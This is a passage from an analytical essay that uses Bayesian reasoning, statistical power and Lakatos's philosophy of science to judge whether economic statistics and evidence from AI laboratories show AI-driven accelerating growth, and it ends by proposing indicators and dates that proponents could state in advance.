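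### How many high grades would chance produce?

If a series has merely fluctuated around its 2010 level, it has a 20% chance of a mild or strong grade and a 5% chance of a strong one. Twelve such series would therefore produce an average of 12 × 0.20 = 2.4 grades of mild or better, including 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 strong ones. They would also produce 2.4 contradictory grades. The last column of this table assumes that the series are independent:

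| Grade | Average from chance alone | July 2026 | Probability of a result at least this favourable to acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild or strong | 2.4 | 6 | 2% |
| Strong | 0.6 | 2 | 12% |
| Contradictory | 2.4 | 0 | 7% |

The 2% probability is sensitive to small changes. It was 7% in May, when five grades were mild or better, and the entire difference comes from one interest rate crossing the 80th percentile.

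The series are not independent, either. They fall into about five groups: output and productivity (three series), capital's share (three), information capital (three), energy (two) and the interest rate (one). For example, software is part of two of the information series, and a recession lowers both output and productivity growth. If all the series in a group always moved together, the average number of high grades from chance would still be 2.4, but the probability of getting six or more would rise from 2% to 12%, and the probability of no contradictory grades would rise from 7% to 33%. Series within a group sometimes get different grades, so the true probabilities probably lie between these values.

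Trends that began before modern AI are a bigger problem. Both strong grades went to series with a long upward trend, and such a series scores well under the lab's method just by continuing to rise as before. Capital's share probably had the further advantage of starting above the centre of the simulations. Most of its rise since 2001 came before 2010 and it was then flat for nearly a decade, so a straight line fitted to 1997–2019 probably runs below its actual level in 2010.

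Without those two series, four of the remaining ten have a mild grade and none has a strong one. Chance alone would produce two grades of mild or better on average, and four or more about 12% of the time even if the series were independent.

Even a surplus too large to be due to chance would show only that something has changed since 2010. The pandemic, higher public debt, market power and the war-related rise in oil prices have all affected one or more of these series. Strong grades for output and productivity growth would be harder to attribute to old trends, because productivity growth was slowing before 2019. But an ordinary boom raises output growth, TFP growth and output per hour together, so strong grades on all three might be only slightly more surprising than a strong grade on one.

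## How much a failed test should count against the theory

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near, but he gave no probability, and readers have drawn different conclusions from his results. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counts four of six predictions as rejected. He treats this as the failure of one of many possible models, and thinks it sets a good standard for the next.

One reader of Hanson's post answered with a rough model in which a computer with the processing power of a human brain adds $1,000 a year to world output. In 20 years such a computer costs $1,000, so if the world spends $1 trillion on them, output rises by $1 trillion. Ten years later they cost $1 each, and the same spending adds a thousand trillion. If costs halve every year and the world economy is worth about $100 trillion, growth passes 20% about five years after computers add their first trillion.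 Ten years before they add that first trillion, they add only 0.001% to output. Under this model, a singularity would therefore leave almost no early trace in economic statistics. The model's weak point is its assumption that each computer always adds $1,000 a year. Another commenter noted that a calculation might lose value as quickly as it gets cheaper.

Others who replied to Nordhaus accept his results as some evidence against a singularity soon, but object that he relies on fairly little short-term data and on a model that makes much stronger assumptions about technology than Roodman's long-run extrapolation does. One would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50% based on economic extrapolation alone, but still sees a meaningful chance that it comes soon.

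A more radical objection, from a forum thread on Nordhaus's article, is that if machines start improving themselves only after crossing some threshold of ability, the effect is "almost by definition invisible in present data". Nordhaus, by contrast, expects the displacement of workers to "flash warning signals" long before it is complete.

### Weighing a null result

These readers disagree mainly about how probable Nordhaus's results would be if the theory were true. That probability matters because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a theory by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false.

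The probabilities in this example are invented. Someone gives the theory a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Productivity growth then shows no visible acceleration, which would be 95% likely if the theory were false.

| What the theory says | Probability of no visible acceleration if it is true | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth is five years away | 5% | 0.05 | 1% |
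| Explosive growth is decades away | 70% | 0.74 | 16% |
| Growth explodes after a threshold, without earlier signs | 95% | 1 | 20% |

The same data nearly refute the theory in the first row but have no bearing on the one in the last. People who take acceleration seriously usually give some probability to several of these theories. Suppose the 20% consists of 5% for explosive growth in five years and 15% for explosive growth in some later decade. After the null result, these fall to 0.3% and 12%. The total probability of acceleration falls by less than half, but anyone who still believes in it should expect it much later. One reply to Nordhaus argues similarly that the recent decades of stagnation should delay an extrapolation like Roodman's by at least 20 to 40 years.

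Several failed tests count more against the theory than a single failed test only if they are separate evidence. Four independent null results, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.74, would reduce a 20% belief in the theory to 7%. If all four result from the same slow productivity growth, belief would fall only to 16%, the same as after one null result. Nordhaus's tests partly overlap, so their effect is somewhere in between.

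### How large a change would be visible

The probability of a null result depends on the power of the test, which can be roughly estimated for productivity growth. Annual growth in American output per hour has had a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 percentage points over the post-war period.

If each year's departure from the average is independent, the standard error is 1.5/√10 = 0.47 points for a decade's average and √2 times that, or 0.67 points, for the difference between two decades. Growth therefore has to rise by about 1.1 points (1.645 × 0.67) from one decade to the next to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. For an 80% chance of passing that test, the true increase has to be about 1.7 points.

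For comparison, Nordhaus's model with σ = 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year produces average growth of 5.6% in the first decade and 7.1% in the second. This assumes that capital starts with a third of income and output is growing at 5%. If information capital starts with only 4% of income, growth barely increases between the two decades. The table also includes the hyperbola that starts at 2% growth and reaches infinity in year 50.

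| Path | Rise in growth between the first two decades (points) | Chance of detecting it | Belief after a null result, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's model, capital starting with a third of income | 1.5 | 71% | 7% |
| Hyperbola reaching infinity in year 50 | 0.6 | 25% | 17% |
| Nordhaus's model, information capital starting with 4% of income | 0.1 | 7% | Just under 20% |
| No acceleration | 0 | 5% | – |

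The version the test can detect is already false, because it requires an economy that starts out growing at 5%. The test can hardly detect the more realistic version, in which information capital starts small. Even comparing two 30-year periods would detect it only about 40% of the time. Lower volatility wouldn't help much. With a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 1.5, the chance of detecting it over two decades is 8%.

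Productivity growth can still be a powerful test of theories that predict a larger acceleration. The models that Jones tested in 1995 implied that it would rise from 2% to about 10%, a difference of some 12 standard errors. It stayed flat, which was enough to refute them.

The same arithmetic applies to evidence that seems to favor the theory. The rise in productivity growth since 2019, from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, is about one standard error for periods of these lengths, so on this simple test it could easily be due to chance.

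### The theory or its assumptions

A theory of growth makes predictions about published statistics only when combined with further assumptions, such as that statisticians measure output properly. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it for physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who extended it to all knowledge.

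Each of Nordhaus's tests depends on assumptions of this kind. The test of capital's share assumes competitive markets, and the test of the capital-output ratio assumes accurate adjustments for quality. The capital-output test also works only if the theory predicts a clear direction for the ratio, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab doubts that it does.

Critics sometimes argue that because a failed test never isolates the theory, believers can always blame an assumption. That is logically true, but blaming an assumption has a cost that can be calculated. Take the theory that explosive growth is five years away, again with a 20% chance at the start, and add a 90% chance that the statistics would show it. (These numbers are also invented.) The possibilities are:

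| Possibility | Probability beforehand | Probability of a null result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true, statistics sound | 18% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Theory true, statistics miss it | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Theory false | 80% | 95% | 76% |

Dividing by the total of 78.7% lowers belief in the theory to 3.4%. This is only slightly higher than the 1% in the earlier example, where the statistics were certain to be sound. Two thirds of the remaining belief is in the second row, so anyone who still expects explosive growth within five years should think the statistics are probably missing it, and should look for evidence of that.

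### Repairs that predict and repairs that only rescue

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect a theory by changing an assumption. For example, when the planet Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. He calculated where that planet should be, and observers found Neptune there in 1846. He later proposed another unknown planet to account for Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it.

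Lakatos called a series of repairs to a theory *progressive* if it predicts new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be true. He called it *degenerating* if the repairs only explain failures after they happen. The usual defences of accelerating growth differ widely by this standard.

**Mismeasurement.** This repair makes new predictions about the industries and countries that use a lot of information technology. Nordhaus checked the industries and Syverson the countries, and neither found the predicted pattern. Like Le Verrier's second planet, it was reasonable to look for but was not there. The current claim that the statistics miss the benefits of AI is a new claim about a different technology, and it needs similar evidence.

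**Lags.** Any disappointing year can be explained by saying that firms need more time. The productivity J-curve is a better version of this argument because it predicts that measured growth, which is too low while firms make unrecorded investments, will later be too high. Those investments could hardly keep growing unnoticed for more than a decade, so anyone who uses the J-curve to explain weak productivity growth in 2025 should expect measured growth to be too high by the mid-2030s at the latest.

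The idea that growth will accelerate once machines reach some threshold goes back to Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines. That was half a century before Nordhaus's tests, so nobody invented the idea to rescue the theory from them. But if the threshold is unspecified, the idea predicts nothing new, because a believer can explain any year without an acceleration by saying that machines have not reached the threshold yet.

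A predicted threshold is testable if its location is specified. In Trammell and Korinek's robot example, growth takes off once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. Economists could measure both, and if capital passed that point with no effect on growth, the model would be wrong. The threshold in Jones's weak-links account is vaguer, because it is the point at which machines can do the vast majority of tasks. Someone who expects a threshold, and so doesn't count current statistics as evidence against a sudden takeoff, can't count the recent rise in capital's share as evidence for one.

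Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have debated how sudden the takeoff would be. Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could quickly become far more intelligent than people, expects much less warning than Christiano does. They disagree mainly about the period before superintelligence rather than after it. Christiano's test is whether world output will double within four years before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, almost exactly Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity. If Christiano is right, economic statistics should show an extraordinary boom before the most extreme changes, but they may not if Yudkowsky is right.

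### Passed tests

Supporters also need to ask how likely a favourable result would be if the theory were false. Between 2001 and 2010, capital's share of American nonfarm business income rose by 6.9 percentage points. In Nordhaus's model, with capital starting at a third of income, the share rises by almost exactly that much in the first decade, which is a striking success for the theory if judged by this number alone.

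Offshoring, market power and changes in accounting could have produced much of the rise in capital's share, and productivity growth slowed during the decade. Suppose a rise in capital's share has a probability of 90% if the theory is true and 60% if it is false (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and observing the rise would increase a 20% belief in the theory to only 27%. The quality-adjusted capital-output ratio should have risen along with capital's share, but it stayed roughly flat. A supporter who accepts the first result but blames the second on bad data is holding the failed test to a stricter standard than the passed one.

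Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. If productivity growth reached 4%, they could attribute the first year to the business cycle, the second to falling oil prices and the third to a revision of the employment figures. Each explanation might be reasonable, but together they would look like the degenerating repairs that Lakatos criticised. Sceptics, too, should therefore say what would change their minds.

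How much a test result should change belief in the theory depends heavily on the probability of an ordinary boom. Under the theory that explosive growth is decades away, the chance of visible acceleration now is 30%. If that chance is only 5% when the theory is false, seeing acceleration raises belief from 20% to 60%. If ordinary booms are common enough to make it 25%, seeing acceleration raises belief only to 23%, and failing to see it hardly lowers belief. The computer boom of 1996–2004 raised productivity growth to 3.3% a year and then faded, so a short burst of similar growth now would be weak evidence for the theory.

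### Faster progress inside AI laboratories

Economic statistics might be flat because the acceleration has not spread beyond AI research. Evidence from AI laboratories could then reveal it earlier, and several indicators began to rise faster in 2026.

In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of several models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

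METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitting a line with one bend to data on 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five months at the new pace, compared with about three years at the old one, so OpenAI's expectation could be tested soon.

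There are several reasons for caution:

- A line with one bend describes a change from one steady pace to another. Growth that keeps accelerating would need further bends, each to a steeper slope.
- Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.
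- The loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point while publishing a similar curve for the AI company Anthropic. On OpenAI's curve, GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 after almost three years, although models had become far more capable in that time. Part of the bend may therefore reflect progress moving back to pretraining, rather than progress in AI as a whole becoming seven times faster.

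Measures of what finished models can do show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four such measures, and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. This is a better method than judging curves by how closely they fit past data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but all three results have the same cause, the arrival of models that reason step by step before answering. A single invention like this could raise the pace once without leading to continued acceleration.

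#### Is AI speeding up its own development?

For the research loop, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its size. If laboratories progress faster because they spend more, the acceleration ends when the money runs out, but if AI is doing the research, each improvement could help produce the next.

OpenAI attributes its 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It ruled out additional computing power as the cause and credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic removed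 much of the supporting evidence from the public version of the analysis, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's best estimate is well above that, although the bottom of its range meets the top of his. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone would not clearly show a lasting acceleration. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included, and outsiders can't test those.

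Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers vary widely. METR (2026) cites self-reported speed-ups of about two and four times from two reports, both of which carry strong caveats. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that the true speed-up at Anthropic is plausibly above two times, because its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI.

The benefit of producing eight times as much code depends on bottlenecks in the rest of research. Suppose coding is a third of research by value. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else is 1, research becomes 8^(1/3) = 2 times as productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, it becomes only 1.4 times as productive. Bottlenecks therefore matter within a single laboratory, just as they decide whether machines can accelerate the whole economy.

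AI performance on real work also seems to lag behind performance on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares popular forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

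#### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Flat economic data don't contradict faster AI research, because research raises growth only if better models do more useful work, firms adopt them, and the remaining human tasks don't hold production back. In 1965 the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon accepted the first condition. As Nordhaus recounts, Simon believed that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected productivity growth to continue without accelerating greatly. Nordhaus thinks Simon's premise should have led him to the opposite conclusion.

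Bayes' rule can combine the evidence from AI research with the economic data, again using invented probabilities. Suppose a doubling in the pace of AI research is 80% likely if the economy is going to accelerate and 30% likely if it isn't, because bottlenecks elsewhere might absorb the gains. The likelihood ratio is then 2.7. If the theory predicts explosive growth decades from now, the flat economic data have a ratio of 0.74, and the two together raise belief in the theory from 20% to 33%. If it predicts explosive growth in five years, with visible signs already, the economic data have a ratio of 0.05, and belief still falls to about 3%.

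A proponent could fairly object that the second theory is too strict, because a research loop that started in late 2025 would not have had time to affect national productivity. This makes the likelihood ratio for the economic data close to 1, but the proponent must then say how long the effects should take to arrive.

### What to state in advance

A proponent should name an indicator, the size of the change and a date by which it should happen. Von Foerster named all three in 1960, so it is clear that the forecast failed. Nordhaus's prediction of a rising capital share has an indicator and a direction but no minimum size. Christiano's doubling test has an indicator and a size but gives only the order of events, not a date. Kwa's model, also among METR's notes, is more specific and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

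The table gives examples of commitments that would make each version of the theory testable. A proponent could choose different dates, provided they did so before seeing the data.

| Claim | Indicator | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are replacing workers as in Nordhaus's model | Capital's share of income and the quality-adjusted capital-output ratio | If the share rises from 47% to 50%, the ratio rises by about 36% (with σ = 1.25) | 2032 |
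| AI is accelerating productivity | Average growth of output per hour | At least 4% a year, clearly above the 1996–2004 boom | 2027–2036 |
| Unrecorded investment is hiding the gains | Total factor productivity growth in the industries that adopted AI first | At least one point above its 2007–2019 average | 2035 |
| AI research is feeding on itself | Pretraining loss on a fixed sample, and success on real tasks | Loss falling by clearly more than 0.156 a year, with task length also growing faster than in 2026 | End of 2028 |
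| Growth will explode after a threshold | Share of AI research that machines do, then growth of world output | 99% of research, then output growth above 20% a year | 2032 for research, 2042 for output |

The capital example requires two indicators to move together because market power could raise capital's share without changing the capital-output ratio. The productivity target is well above the 1.1-point rise needed to rule out chance because a smaller improvement could be another computer boom.

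Proponents should also say how likely their prediction would be to miss its target even if the theory were right. If they put that chance at 5%, a miss should make them lose most of their confidence in the theory. They would lose very little if they put it at 90%, but then they should not expect a sceptic to be impressed that the theory has survived.
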